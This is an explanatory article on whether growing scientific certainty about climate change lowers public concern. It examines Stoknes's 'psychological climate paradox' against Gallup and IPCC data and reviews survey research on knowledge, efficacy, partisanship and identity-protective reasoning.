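# Does firmer science make the public less concerned? Scientific certainty, concern and willingness to act

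## What does it mean to say that firmer science lowers public concern?

Scientists' certainty about a risk and the public's concern about it can move in different directions. Researchers in psychology, political science and science communication have studied this relation mostly through climate change, because climate scientists gathered evidence over several decades while pollsters kept asking people how worried they were. Some writers concluded from that record that concern falls as the science becomes firmer, and some writers on AI risk have since applied this conclusion to their own field. People often confuse the question of how certainty affects concern with the question of how much certainty a person or a government needs before it makes sense to pay for protection. The two questions can have different answers. The public may worry little about a well-established risk, and a cheap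 precaution may be worth taking against a risk that scientists have barely begun to study.

### The psychological climate paradox

The best-known version of the claim comes from Per Espen Stoknes, a Norwegian psychologist and economist. Stoknes (2014), in *Rethinking climate communications and the 'psychological climate paradox'*, pointed to "a growing discrepancy" between increasing scientific certainty that humans are disturbing the climate and decreasing public concern and support for ambitious climate policy, particularly in wealthy countries. He called this the psychological climate paradox. In *How Can We Make People Care About Climate Change?*, a later Truthout interview about his book on the subject, he said more strongly that "the more the evidence accumulates, the less concerned the public is," and called the pattern "a complete mystery" from a rational point of view. The 2014 wording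 describes two trends occurring together, while the interview wording sounds more like a law that each new report from the UN's climate science panel lowers concern a little.

The finding that firmer science lowers public concern is puzzling only if you expect information to produce concern. This expectation is called the knowledge-deficit (or information-deficit) model, which holds that people are unconvinced because they lack facts, and that more facts will convince them. In *If it's so important, why doesn't it sink in?*, a short article from February 2014, Stoknes blamed the model for a good deal of failed climate communication, in which scientists and environmental groups responded to public indifference with more graphs and figures.

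Critics did more to define the deficit model than anyone who believed in it. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the name to a draft paper that Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and society, wrote against the idea for a 1988 workshop. She found hardly a trace of the model in a 1985 Royal Society report that people commonly blame for it. One of the earliest articles to set the model out took its example from a book by J. H. Fremlin on the risks of power production. Fremlin complained that people worried too much about energy supplies and too little about hazards in what they ate, drank and breathed. He put this down to ignorance, which implies that better information would have lowered worry about energy.

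In its general form, as described in *Communication Gap*, a 2009 article on science communication, the model holds that laypeople would agree with the experts if they understood the facts. Knowledge could therefore raise or lower their concern, depending on how worried the experts are. Climate scientists are worried, so for climate change the model implies that more information brings more concern. Stoknes's two trends seem to refute that, but they do so only if the information reached the public. Evidence can pile up in journals for years without the public learning much of it, and in that case falling concern is weak evidence about how people respond to certainty.

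### Three claims in one sentence

"Firmer science lowers concern" can mean that average concern fell over the years while the evidence accumulated. Testing this requires asking comparable samples the same survey question over many years and having a record of what scientists knew in each year. It can also mean that better-informed people worry less than others do at the same time, which a single survey can test by measuring both knowledge and worry. Finally, it can mean that telling people the science is certain makes them less concerned than they would otherwise have been. This causal claim needs stronger evidence, and the cleanest test is an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the message.

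An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A town of 100 adults learns that a chemical may be leaking into its water. In year 1 there is one weak study. By year 10 there are twenty good ones, which confirm that the harm is as large as people first feared. Meanwhile the town's main employer has closed, and worry about work has lowered everyone's worry about the water by two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

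| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who know the research | 20 | 40 |
| Their average worry | 8 | 6 |
| Average worry of the other residents | 6 | 4 |
| Town average | 6.4 | 4.8 |

The claim about time is true here, because average worry fell from 6.4 to 4.8 as the evidence grew. The claim about people is false, because residents who know the research are two points more worried than the rest in both years. Suppose that in year 10 the health office writes to a randomly chosen half of the residents to tell them that scientists are sure of the harm. Afterwards, those who got the letter average 5.3 and the others still average 4.8, so the causal claim is false too. If the employer had stayed open, the spread of knowledge would have raised the town average to 6.8.

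If most of the people who know the research work at the plant that leaks the chemical, they may well worry less out of loyalty or for the sake of their jobs, even if the research calmed none of them. And a letter saying that the experts have the problem in hand could leave its readers less worried than they would otherwise have been, even in a year when a fish kill in the river raises everyone's worry.

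Real data show a similar pattern. Kühner and Zacher (2026), in *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, surveyed 1,152 German adults up to four times over nine months, using two different tests of climate knowledge. People who knew more worried more, though the link was weak (standardised coefficients of 0.16 and 0.08, where 0 means no link). When the same person scored above their own usual level, their worry hardly changed (0.02 on one test and practically zero on the other). Differences between people are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a person learns something, although average knowledge did not change over the nine months and some changes in scores may have come from lucky guesses. The result also depended on the measure, as people who knew more reported less climate anxiety, which the survey measured through trouble concentrating or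 getting work done.

In *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation*, a 2025 study in China, Germany and the United States, participants reported more concern after reading a pro-climate statement and less after reading an anti-climate one. This is evidence against the idea that people generally recoil from climate information. But it doesn't show whether certainty itself lowers concern, because the statements differed in much more than how sure they sounded. A better test of that causal claim would keep the message the same and vary only the confidence it attributes to scientists.

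The size of such effects is hard to read from the raw numbers. Half a point of worry, as in the town, is a lot where everybody gives nearly the same answer and little where answers are all over the scale. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is the effect size *d*:

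*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation of the two groups, pooled

With a standard deviation of 2.5 in the town, the letter's effect is *d* = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary labels of small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8, but warns that they are arbitrary. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that the statistician Jacob Cohen, who proposed the labels, admitted this too. Suppose we draw one letter reader and one non-reader at random. If the letter had no effect, the reader would be the more worried of the two half the time. If the answers follow a bell curve, this rises to about 56 percent at *d* = 0.2 and about 64 percent at *d* = 0.5. Small effects can still matter a great deal, since Lakens mentions a measure that reliably reduces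 suicides with a *d* of only 0.1.

### What counts as concern

In a 2014 article, Stoknes moves within a few lines from falling concern to falling priority and weak support for policy. Stoknes also acknowledges there that solid majorities in most Western countries report some or high concern, but that the issue ranks low against others. Concern, priority and support for policy are different quantities, and surveys measure them with different questions.

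Concern is how worried people say they are. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, a 2024 study, asked "How worried are you about climate change?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Salience is how high an issue ranks against other issues when people vote, campaign or set priorities. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important issue facing the country. Policy support is approval of particular measures. Willingness to act is readiness to give something up, whether by changing one's behaviour, paying money or voting for a policy that will raise one's own living expenses. Policy support and willingness to act partly overlap. In *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, a dataset from 63 countries, participants rated both higher carbon taxes on fuel and more charging stations for electric cars. Someone who backs the tax accepts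 a cost, while someone who backs the charging stations may not expect to pay anything. The project also measured participants' effort on a task, to check what they would do as well as what they said.

Helen, an invented British voter, rates her worry about climate change at 6 out of 7. She considers hospitals the most important issue, followed by rents and immigration, and climate is not in her top five. She would like the government to build more wind farms, but she would vote against any party that raised her gas bill to pay for them, and she has no plans to stop flying to Spain. Her concern about climate change is high, but its salience to her is low, and she supports climate policy only if it costs her nothing. If hospital waiting times doubled next year, climate would fall further down her list without her worrying about it any less. A pollster who tracked only priorities would wrongly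 conclude that the public had stopped caring.

In *Public opinion on climate change*, Crawley, Coffé and Chapman (2019) surveyed 787 people in the United Kingdom in 2018 and used a statistical method to sort them into five groups with similar patterns of answers. Members of the two largest groups were convinced that climate change is happening, but either ranked it low or were wary of government action. Crawley and colleagues also cite earlier polls in which 77 percent of people in Britain called climate change a very or somewhat serious problem in 2015, but 2 percent named it as the country's most important issue in a study a year later.

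American attitudes are similar. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which more than half of Americans called climate change a very or moderately big problem, in an election year when prices, war in the Middle East and AI overshadowed it. University of Chicago's *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change* describes Americans as "not very willing to pay for climate action".

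Stoknes came close to this distinction later. Trellis' *What we think about when we try not to think*, an excerpt from his book, says that typically 40 to 60 percent of people are already concerned and describes the remaining task as turning that concern into priority. On that account, much of the paradox is about salience, which a theory of why people fail to worry would not explain.

### What counts as firmer science

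"Firmer science" also needs defining, because scientists can be unsure in several ways. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) distinguished four types of uncertainty, and *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) used three. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge due to missing or weak evidence. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts. Technical uncertainty is stated in numbers, such as an error range or a probability.

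*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) gives examples from medicine and calls epistemic uncertainty "deficient". A researcher who warns that a result may not hold because the sample was small is reporting epistemic uncertainty. Researchers who contradict one another on whether red meat causes cancer leave the public with consensus uncertainty. A doctor who gives the risk of a side effect from acne medicine as a range is conveying technical uncertainty. Reducing one kind of uncertainty does not necessarily reduce the others. For example, a large new study may fill a gap in the evidence but cause a dispute over its methods.

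How firm the science is and how bad the harm is are separate questions. In the abstract of his 2014 article, Stoknes writes that climate science has supplied ever more reliable data and models, "thereby indicating increasingly severe impacts". The "thereby" is unjustified, because more reliable data can just as well point to milder impacts. In the invented town, suppose that scientists in year 1 gave even odds that the chemical causes kidney disease, with 40 cases a year if it does. The expected harm was then 0.5 × 40 = 20 cases a year. By year 10 they are sure that it causes 2 cases a year. The science is much firmer, but the expected harm has fallen from 20 cases a year to 2. Residents who worry less than before have understood the research correctly, and a campaign to restore their old level of concern would mislead them.

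For climate change, this innocent explanation works only if scientists came to expect milder effects, but Stoknes argues that they came to expect worse ones. Growing certainty by itself should also affect people very unequally. For someone who already put the chance of a given harm at 95 percent, a rise to 99 percent increases the expected harm by about 4 percent, which is too little for a survey of worry to detect. For someone who started at 20 percent, a rise to 99 percent increases it almost fivefold. Concern should therefore stay roughly flat among people whom scientists convinced early and rise among former doubters who accept the new evidence. If concern fell in either group while the expected damage grew, something other than the content of the science must have lowered it.

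## Did concern about climate change fall as the science became more certain?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, has published six major assessments since 1990, and each has a sentence on whether humans are warming the planet. McSweeney (2021) collected all six sentences in *IPCC*, an article for the website Carbon Brief. Gallup (2025) gives the polling firm's results since 1989 on how much Americans personally worry about global warming. Each IPCC sentence can therefore be compared with the share who worried "a great deal" in the last poll before the assessment and the first poll after it.

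| IPCC assessment | Wording on human influence | Poll before | Poll after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | humankind "is capable of raising" the average surface temperature | 30% (April 1990) | 35% (April 1991) |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | 35% (April 1991) | 24% (October 1997) |
| 2001 | most recent warming is "likely to have been due to the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations" | 40% (April 2000) | 33% (March 2001) |
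| 2007 | "very likely due to the observed increase in anthropogenic greenhouse gas concentrations" | 36% (March 2006) | 41% (March 2007) |
| 2013 | "extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" | 33% (March 2013) | 34% (March 2014) |
| 2021 | "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | 43% (March 2021) | 43% (March 2022) |

In the panel's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 and "extremely likely" at least 95.

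Governments approve these sentences line by line, so the wording is partly a product of diplomacy. According to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996), its chairman, Bert Bolin, told a UN meeting that governments had agreed on the 1995 sentence after "an extensive discussion". McSweeney reports that in 2021 Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the word "unequivocal" before the meeting approved it. But the scientists' own account, in *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021), is also that the evidence for human influence has grown progressively stronger since 1995.

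Scientists' certainty that humans are causing climate change rose and never fell back, but they became less sure about the future of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. In 2013 the panel called a collapse of these currents this century "very unlikely". In 2021 it had only medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would come before 2100.

If every new assessment lowered concern a little, the later poll in each row would show the smaller number. It does in two of the six rows, but neither drop is good evidence of such an effect. The polls before and after the 1995 assessment were more than six years apart. The drop around 2001 may be due to the time of year, since Gallup polled in April 2000 but in March 2001. In 1999 it polled in both months, and worry about global warming was six points higher in April, as was worry about polluted rivers and lakes. Around the other four assessments, worry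 changed by at most five points, a difference that can easily come from chance in samples of about 1,000 people.

The large fall in worry, from 41 percent in March 2007 to 25 percent in March 2011, came between two of the panel's assessments, when its latest finding was still "very likely". Worry then rose to 45 percent in 2017 and 46 percent in 2020, and was 44 percent in March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Because worry recovered while certainty kept rising, rising certainty cannot by itself explain the earlier fall.

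The American decline was also much shorter than the few decades of falling concern that Stoknes described. In Gallup's polls, 35 percent of Americans worried a great deal in 1989. In March 2014, when he revised his article, 34 percent did, and concern had been recovering for three years. Gallup asked about the "greenhouse effect" or global warming until 2009, then about global warming alone until 2014, but the rise from 32 percent in 2015 to 45 percent in 2017 came under a single wording.

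The public did not share the panel's growing certainty when concern was falling. The proportion of Americans who blamed human activity for rising temperatures fell from 61 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2010, then rose to 68 percent in 2017. Gallup asked about both human causation and worry in 22 of the years from 2001 to 2026, and belief in human causation and worry tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't prove that belief drives worry, because politics or the economy could move both. But if conviction made people calmer, we would expect worry to fall as belief rose.

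### What pushed concern down

Gallup asks about other environmental problems in the same interviews, which provides a rough comparison group.

| Share worrying "a great deal" about | 2007 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 41% | 25% | 45% |
| Air pollution | 46% | 36% | 47% |
| Pollution of rivers and lakes | 53% | 46% | 57% |
| Pollution of drinking water | 58% | 51% | 63% |
| Loss of rain forests | 43% | 34% | 44% |
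| Extinction of species | 39% | 34% | 44% |

Worry about all of these problems fell and then recovered, and the progress of climate science doesn't explain why worry about polluted rivers did so. On average, worry about the other five problems fell about 8 points by 2011, compared with 16 for global warming, and then rose about 11 points by 2017, compared with 20. So roughly half of the movement in climate concern looks like a general change in how much Americans worried about the environment.

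Capstick, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2014), in *International trends in public perceptions of climate change*, looked beyond the United States. They narrowed 2,610 publications to 57 studies and treated most differences of less than six points between polls as possible noise. Scepticism grew in the late 2000s in the United States, Britain, Australia and parts of continental Europe, but concern tended to rise in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. They cite Gallup polls from 111 countries, which asked whether climate change was a serious threat to respondents and their families. Between 2007–2008 and 2010, the share who said it was fell from 63 to 53 percent in the United States and from 66 to 56 percent in Western Europe. It rose from 67 to 73 percent in Latin America and from 42 to 60 percent in the Philippines. The world average went from 41 to 42 percent. The IPCC's findings were the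 same in all of these places, so something else must explain the differences.

Britain fits Stoknes's description best. The share of people there who expressed concern fell from 82 percent in 2005 to 71 percent in 2010 and 60 percent in 2013.

Few researchers had tested the causes of these changes. Many commentators blamed "Climategate", the release in late 2009 of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, but Capstick and colleagues point out that concern in Britain and the United States was already falling by then. They found only three studies that tracked both opinion and possible economic causes over time. Scruggs and Benegal compared the economy, sceptical media coverage and short spells of unusual weather as explanations, and concluded that the recession best explained the decline in both the United States and Europe. Shum, using the same European opinion data,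 also found that economic growth affected opinion.

The broadest of these analyses, by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, covered the United States from 2002 to 2010. It considered extreme weather, media coverage, the spread of scientific information, the economy, American war deaths, and statements and votes in Congress. Cues from politicians had the largest effect. Those from Democrats raised concern, while those from Republicans lowered it. More media coverage also raised concern, while a weak economy and deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan lowered it. Scientific information is not among the major influences that Capstick and colleagues list from this study. The study is about as close as this literature comes to a direct test of Stoknes's claim, and it suggests that the state of the science had little effect on public concern in either direction.

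Psychologists often explain the economic effect by a "finite pool of worry", meaning that people who start worrying about their jobs worry less about the climate. Gallup (2017) noted that concern had risen over the previous two years as the economy improved, which fits this idea, but also that two winters had been unusually warm. The pandemic fits the idea less well. In March 2021, after a year of Covid-19, 43 percent of Americans still worried a great deal about global warming, barely down from 46 percent a year earlier. Either the pool is larger than the theory assumes, or party loyalty had by then fixed most people's answers.

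International polls since Stoknes's article show rising concern. Clean Energy Wire's *Global surveys show people's growing concern about climate change* reports that the average share of people calling climate change a major threat in Pew Research Center surveys rose from 54 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2017 and 71 percent in 2022. Pew surveyed a slightly different set of countries each time, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Still, a gain of 17 points in eight years is hard to reconcile with a general rule that concern falls as evidence accumulates.

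### Democrats and Republicans

The American average combines opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans attributed global warming to pollution from human activities. By 2026, the figures were 90 percent and 28 percent, while independents had edged up from 59 to 65 percent. Worry also diverged by party. Between the 2009 to 2016 period and the years since, the average share who told Gallup they worried a great deal rose from 49 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 29 to 45 percent among independents, but fell from 15 to 11 percent among Republicans. The Republican share reached a low of 6 percent in 2026.

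The claim that concern falls as the science gets firmer therefore describes Republicans much better than the public as a whole. Yet many Republicans did not believe the science was firm. In 2018, Gallup found that 42 percent of them thought most scientists believe global warming is occurring, down from 53 percent the year before, while Democrats stayed at 86 percent. A scientific consensus is unlikely to have reduced concern among people who doubted it existed.

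The makeup of the Republican Party also changed between 2001 and 2026. Average concern among Republicans can fall without any of them becoming less concerned, if voters who grow alarmed about the climate leave the party. Polls that draw a fresh sample each year can't show how much of the trend comes from such departures.

### Stoknes's five barriers

Stoknes attributed the paradox to five psychological barriers, which he called distance, doom, dissonance, denial and identity. If these barriers are permanent, they could explain why concern is always lower than the danger warrants, but not why it fell after 2007 and rose after 2011. For them to explain those changes, a barrier must have grown and then shrunk, or something else must have triggered its effect and later stopped it.

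Stoknes argues that people jump out of the way of a speeding truck, but that an invisible gas whose worst effects lie in 2050 or in Bangladesh does not alarm them in the same way. The April 2026 survey in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It found that 68 percent of Americans expected global warming to do at least moderate harm to future generations and 64 percent expected such harm to the world's poor, but only 45 percent expected it for themselves.

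Anne van Valkengoed, an environmental psychologist, and colleagues have disputed the idea that people see climate change as distant, and much of the polling supports them. In the same April survey, 47 percent said that global warming was harming people in the United States "right now", and 46 percent said they had personally experienced its effects. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) puts the share with personal experience above six in ten. The share of Americans who expect a serious threat to their own way of life rose from 25 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2026. Clean Energy Wire cites a 2023 survey in which over 60 percent of people in countries such as the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico considered the personal impact imminent, compared with 20 percent in countries such as Norway and the Netherlands. Norwegians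 who don't consider it imminent may be right, if they have less to fear in the near future. Distance may explain opinion better in Norway, Stoknes's own country, than in most of the world.

Stoknes uses "doom" to describe messages about disaster, cost and sacrifice, which he thinks numb people or drive them away. He cites Feinberg and Willer, who argue that dire warnings breed scepticism because they threaten people's need to believe that the world is just. Capstick and colleagues describe a comparison of British interviews and focus groups from 1997 to 2010, in which people voiced "fatigue" with the subject only in 2010. But Americans who saw the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* in 2004 reported more concern and stronger intentions to act than those who had not. They had chosen to see it, so they may already have differed from other people, but there is no sign that the catastrophe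 put them off. Worry also rose by 20 points between 2011 and 2017, although climate messages did not obviously become more cheerful.

Dissonance is the discomfort of believing one thing and doing another. A smoker who can't quit may recall a healthy aunt who smokes 40 a day. Stoknes gives the climate example of a family that installs a heat pump and then feels it deserves a holiday in Thailand. People have few easy ways to stop driving, flying and heating their homes, so they adjust their beliefs to fit their behaviour instead. He considers this an important part of the backlash after 2007. Unlike distance, dissonance could build up over time and wear concern down. Helen, the worried voter who keeps flying to Spain, should then become a little less worried with every holiday. But this implies a long decline, whereas American worry rebounded within a few years. Cheaper solar panels and electric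 cars might explain the rebound by easing the discomfort, but someone would have to show that people who bought them became more worried than similar people who didn't. The research on smokers is extensive, but Stoknes wrote that studies confirming the same habits of mind about climate were only starting to appear.

The idea of denial comes from Freud, who saw it as a way of keeping anxiety out of the mind. Stoknes counts skipping the news and avoiding the subject as passive denial, and calling climate science a hoax as active denial. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 69 percent of Americans rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends. That could be passive denial, but people would also stay silent if the subject bored them or they wanted to avoid a quarrel. About three quarters of the same sample said they were at least a little interested in news about the causes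 of global warming and its local effects, which would be surprising if they found the subject too distressing to think about. The greater difficulty is that both silence and loud argument count as denial, so it isn't clear what an unconcerned person could do that would be evidence against the theory. Capstick and colleagues found little or no formal analysis of whether denial had changed public opinion.

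Political identity is by far the best-supported explanation. Stoknes argues that people interpret climate news to suit their political group, and that American conservative activists, together with fossil fuel interests and think tanks, turned acceptance of climate science into a mark of being a liberal. This fits Dan Kahan's work on identity-protective reasoning. It also fits the public response to the Clinton administration's 1997 campaign for action on climate change ahead of the Kyoto conference. Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the resulting debate, and Capstick and colleagues report that overall opinion hardly changed because Democrats moved towards the administration's position while Republicans moved away from it. Similarly, a study of the 2009 email affair found that trust in climate scientists fell mainly among people already inclined to be sceptical.

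But identity can also raise concern. In the figures Stoknes quotes, the share of Democratic voters who said that warming had begun rose from 52 percent in 1997 to 76 percent in 2008, while the share of Republican voters fell from 48 to 42 percent. If the two parties were of equal size, the average rose from 50 to 59 percent. The polarisation he describes is real, but it accompanied a rise in acceptance of the science over those years. Polarisation lowers national concern only if the people becoming less concerned outnumber those becoming more concerned, or if their views shift further.

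### Low concern or low salience?

Distance, dissonance and passive denial explain low salience better than they explain low concern. Someone who expects the worst harm in 2050 can worry about it and still put hospitals first, as Helen does, and someone who feels guilty about flying can avoid talking about climate change while still being concerned about it. In discussing dissonance, Stoknes writes that even concerned people "tend to avoid the issue or give the issue less importance".

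Recent American surveys show that people can hear less about global warming without worrying less. According to Leiserowitz and colleagues, the share of people who hear about it in the media at least once a month has fallen from 57 to 39 percent since its peak in the early 2020s. The share who hear people they know talk about it that often has dropped from 25 to 17 percent. Yet in Gallup's polls, the share who worry a great deal was 43 percent in 2021 and 2022 and 44 percent in 2026. In the April 2026 survey, 66 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried, but only 14 percent called the issue extremely important to them personally.

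Psychological barriers specific to climate change may not be needed to explain why people rank it low, though. Stoknes concedes that no political issue can hold a high level of public attention year after year, and a recession or a war will push most slow-moving problems down the list. The ranking also depends on how pollsters ask. In European Union surveys from 2009 to 2013, between 16 and 20 percent of people named climate change as the world's single most serious problem, but about half included it when they could choose several. Capstick and colleagues mention one form of the question in which climate change ranked above every other social issue listed. To show that the barriers keep climate change low on people's lists, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and check whether those who came to feel closer to the problem, or found easier ways to act on it,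 moved it up.

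## Are people who know more about a risk less worried about it?

Opinion trends track average worry, so they can't show whether the people who know most about climate change worry least. The study most often cited for the view that knowledge goes with less worry is *Personal Efficacy, the Information Environment, and Attitudes Toward Global Warming* (2008), by Paul Kellstedt, Sammy Zahran and Arnold Vedlitz. It used a 2004 telephone survey of 1,093 American adults. Respondents who considered themselves better informed about global warming were less concerned about it than otherwise similar people.

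The difference was very small. Respondents rated how informed they were on an 11-point scale, and each step up was associated with a 0.018-point drop in concern on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone who chose the highest rating was therefore about 0.2 points less concerned than someone who chose the lowest and gave the same answers to the other questions.

The result also depends on which differences between people are controlled for. Before adding any controls, Kellstedt and colleagues found that people who felt better informed were more concerned, with a correlation of 0.259 (footnote 7). They attribute the relationship turning negative to their measures of efficacy, which is a person's belief that their own action, or a policy, can change the outcome.

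### How a control variable can reverse a result

Controlling for efficacy means comparing people who have the same amount of it. Here is an invented survey of 200 people, with average concern on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | Well informed | Poorly informed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sense of efficacy | 3.4 (80 people) | 3.5 (20 people) |
| Weak sense of efficacy | 2.4 (20 people) | 2.5 (80 people) |
| Everyone | 3.2 | 2.7 |

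In each of the first two rows, the well informed are 0.1 points less concerned. Overall they are 0.5 points more concerned, because people with a strong sense of efficacy worry more, and most of the well informed have one.

Which comparison is fair depends on why people who read more also feel more able to make a difference. Energetic people may feel that they can make a difference, and so both read more and care more. If so, the comparison within rows is the right one, because it removes a difference that information did not create. But reading about the climate may itself give people a sense of efficacy. Reading would then move them from the second row to the first and raise their concern by almost a point, and the comparison within rows would leave out that rise.

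The second possibility is a serious problem for the 2008 study because its efficacy index includes an item on whether humans are responsible for global warming. Human responsibility is one of the main things people learn by becoming informed. Controlling for the index therefore partly means comparing informed and uninformed people who already agree on the most important finding. This is a little like testing whether biopsy results worry patients by comparing only patients who hold the same belief about whether they have cancer.

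Efficacy may also be a result of concern. Milfont (2012), in *The Interplay Between Knowledge, Perceived Efficacy, and Concern About Global Warming*, surveyed New Zealanders three times over a year and concluded that knowledge raises concern, which raises efficacy. If so, controlling for efficacy misleads in another way. Suppose two people feel equally able to help, one because she is very worried and the other because he has read about what households can do. He knows more and worries less, so comparing them would suggest that knowledge reduces worry, even though his reading did not calm him down.

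The uncontrolled correlation of 0.259 isn't a reliable estimate of how information affects concern either. Worried people probably read more about what worries them, which would make the correlation overstate the effect. But the 2004 survey gives no evidence that information lowered concern.

Efficacy itself had a coefficient of 0.420. The paper translates this into a difference of 1.7 points of concern, but if the index runs from 1 to 4, the difference from bottom to top should be 3 × 0.42, or about 1.3. Even that is about seven times the effect of feeling informed.

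Kellstedt and colleagues also found that people with more confidence in scientists were less concerned, and suggested that these people expect science to solve the problem. Good science could plausibly make the public complacent in this way, and a survey could test this by asking people whether they expect a technical fix. However, Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of 0.365 between trusting scientists and believing in climate change. The two findings are compatible, since someone could believe in climate change because scientists say it is real, yet worry less because scientists are working on it.

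### Trust and party

*The Association of Knowledge with Concern About Global Warming* (Malka, Krosnick and Langer, 2009) also relied on self-rated knowledge, but looked at groups of Americans separately. Among people who trusted scientists on the environment, and among Democrats and independents, those who said they knew more were more concerned. Among Republicans and people who were sceptical of scientists, self-rated knowledge was generally unrelated to concern. The researchers found a similar pattern when they followed the same people over time.

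Malka and colleagues also asked how knowledge might raise concern. Among Democrats and independents who trusted scientists, knowledge was linked to concern through two beliefs: that scientists agree global warming exists, and that humans are a principal cause of it. The belief about human causes is very close to the item in the 2008 efficacy index. If information worries people through these beliefs, Kellstedt and colleagues removed part of the effect they were looking for when they controlled for that index.

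McCright and Dunlap (2011) found the same pattern in a much larger dataset. In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, they combined ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Americans who said they understood global warming better were more worried about it, even after controls for party, ideology, education, income and several other characteristics. The analysis did not control for efficacy. McCright and Dunlap note that their result challenges the 2008 result, and they attribute the difference to how the two studies measured their variables.

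They too found that the link depended on politics. This is the share of each group who said that the effects of global warming had already begun:

| | Say they understand it very well | Say they understand it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 79% | 62% |
| Independents | 68% | 51% |
| Republicans | 37% | 44% |

The table shows belief rather than concern, but the two questions on concern also had a weaker or negative link among Republicans and conservatives. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seem to divide by party on such questions only as they acquire information.

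The simplest explanation is that Democrats and Republicans acquire different information. McCright and Dunlap argue that people take their cues from politicians and media they trust. Since the early 1990s, leading Democrats have mostly repeated what climate scientists say, while leading Republicans and conservative think tanks have promoted a handful of dissenters. A Republican who followed the subject closely in 2008 had probably heard many arguments that the danger was exaggerated. Those arguments, rather than firm science, may well have left him less worried than a neighbour who never thought about it.

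### Science literacy and worldview

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested people's knowledge instead of asking them how much they knew. They gave 1,540 American adults eight questions on basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and fourteen mathematical problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 12 percent worked out that the ball costs five cents. Participants also rated the risk of climate change on a scale from 0 to 10.

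People who scored higher on tests of science literacy and numeracy saw slightly less risk. The correlation was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the two tests combined rated the risk about 0.3 points lower than the average person did.

Values mattered far more than knowledge. The researchers asked people about equality and government interference, and used the answers to identify two opposed groups. Hierarchical individualists, who accept differences in rank and want the government to leave people alone, rated the risk from climate change at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective action, rated it at 7.4.

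The hierarchical individualists also did slightly better on both tests, which accounts for much of the negative link. When Kahan and colleagues controlled for worldview, the coefficient for the combined tests shrank from −0.09 to −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. This control is easier to defend than the one for efficacy, because getting better at problems like the bat-and-ball one is unlikely to change people's views on inequality.

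The study is famous for its result within the two groups. Among egalitarian communitarians, people with higher scores were a little more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while among hierarchical individualists they were a little less worried (−0.12). The most scientifically literate Americans were therefore the most divided, though the difference was modest. According to the published coefficients, the gap between people with strong versions of the two worldviews was about 4.7 points among low scorers and 5.6 among high scorers, so most of the disagreement already existed among people who knew little science.

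### Identity-protective reasoning and its critics

Kahan and colleagues explain the widening by what others call identity-protective reasoning, which means reading evidence in a way that preserves the beliefs of one's own group. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose co-workers might shun him for expressing anxiety about climate change. An English professor in Boston who called the scientific consensus a hoax would be in similar trouble. Neither can affect the climate by changing their mind, because one person's driving and voting are too small to matter, but both could lose friends. So each is personally better off believing what the people around them believe.

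On this account, someone who is good with numbers and evidence is also good at finding flaws in an unwelcome study and merits in a welcome one. If many people protect their friendships in this way, society will be slow to agree about a shared danger, which is bad for everybody. Kahan and colleagues called this their best provisional interpretation and said that experiments should test it.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), an important test, contradicted them. It asked a large, nationally representative sample of Americans to interpret tables of numbers on five contentious issues. People were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, so there was some political bias. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them. If they had been using their skill to defend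 their side, it should have improved their accuracy little or not at all when the answer was unwelcome.

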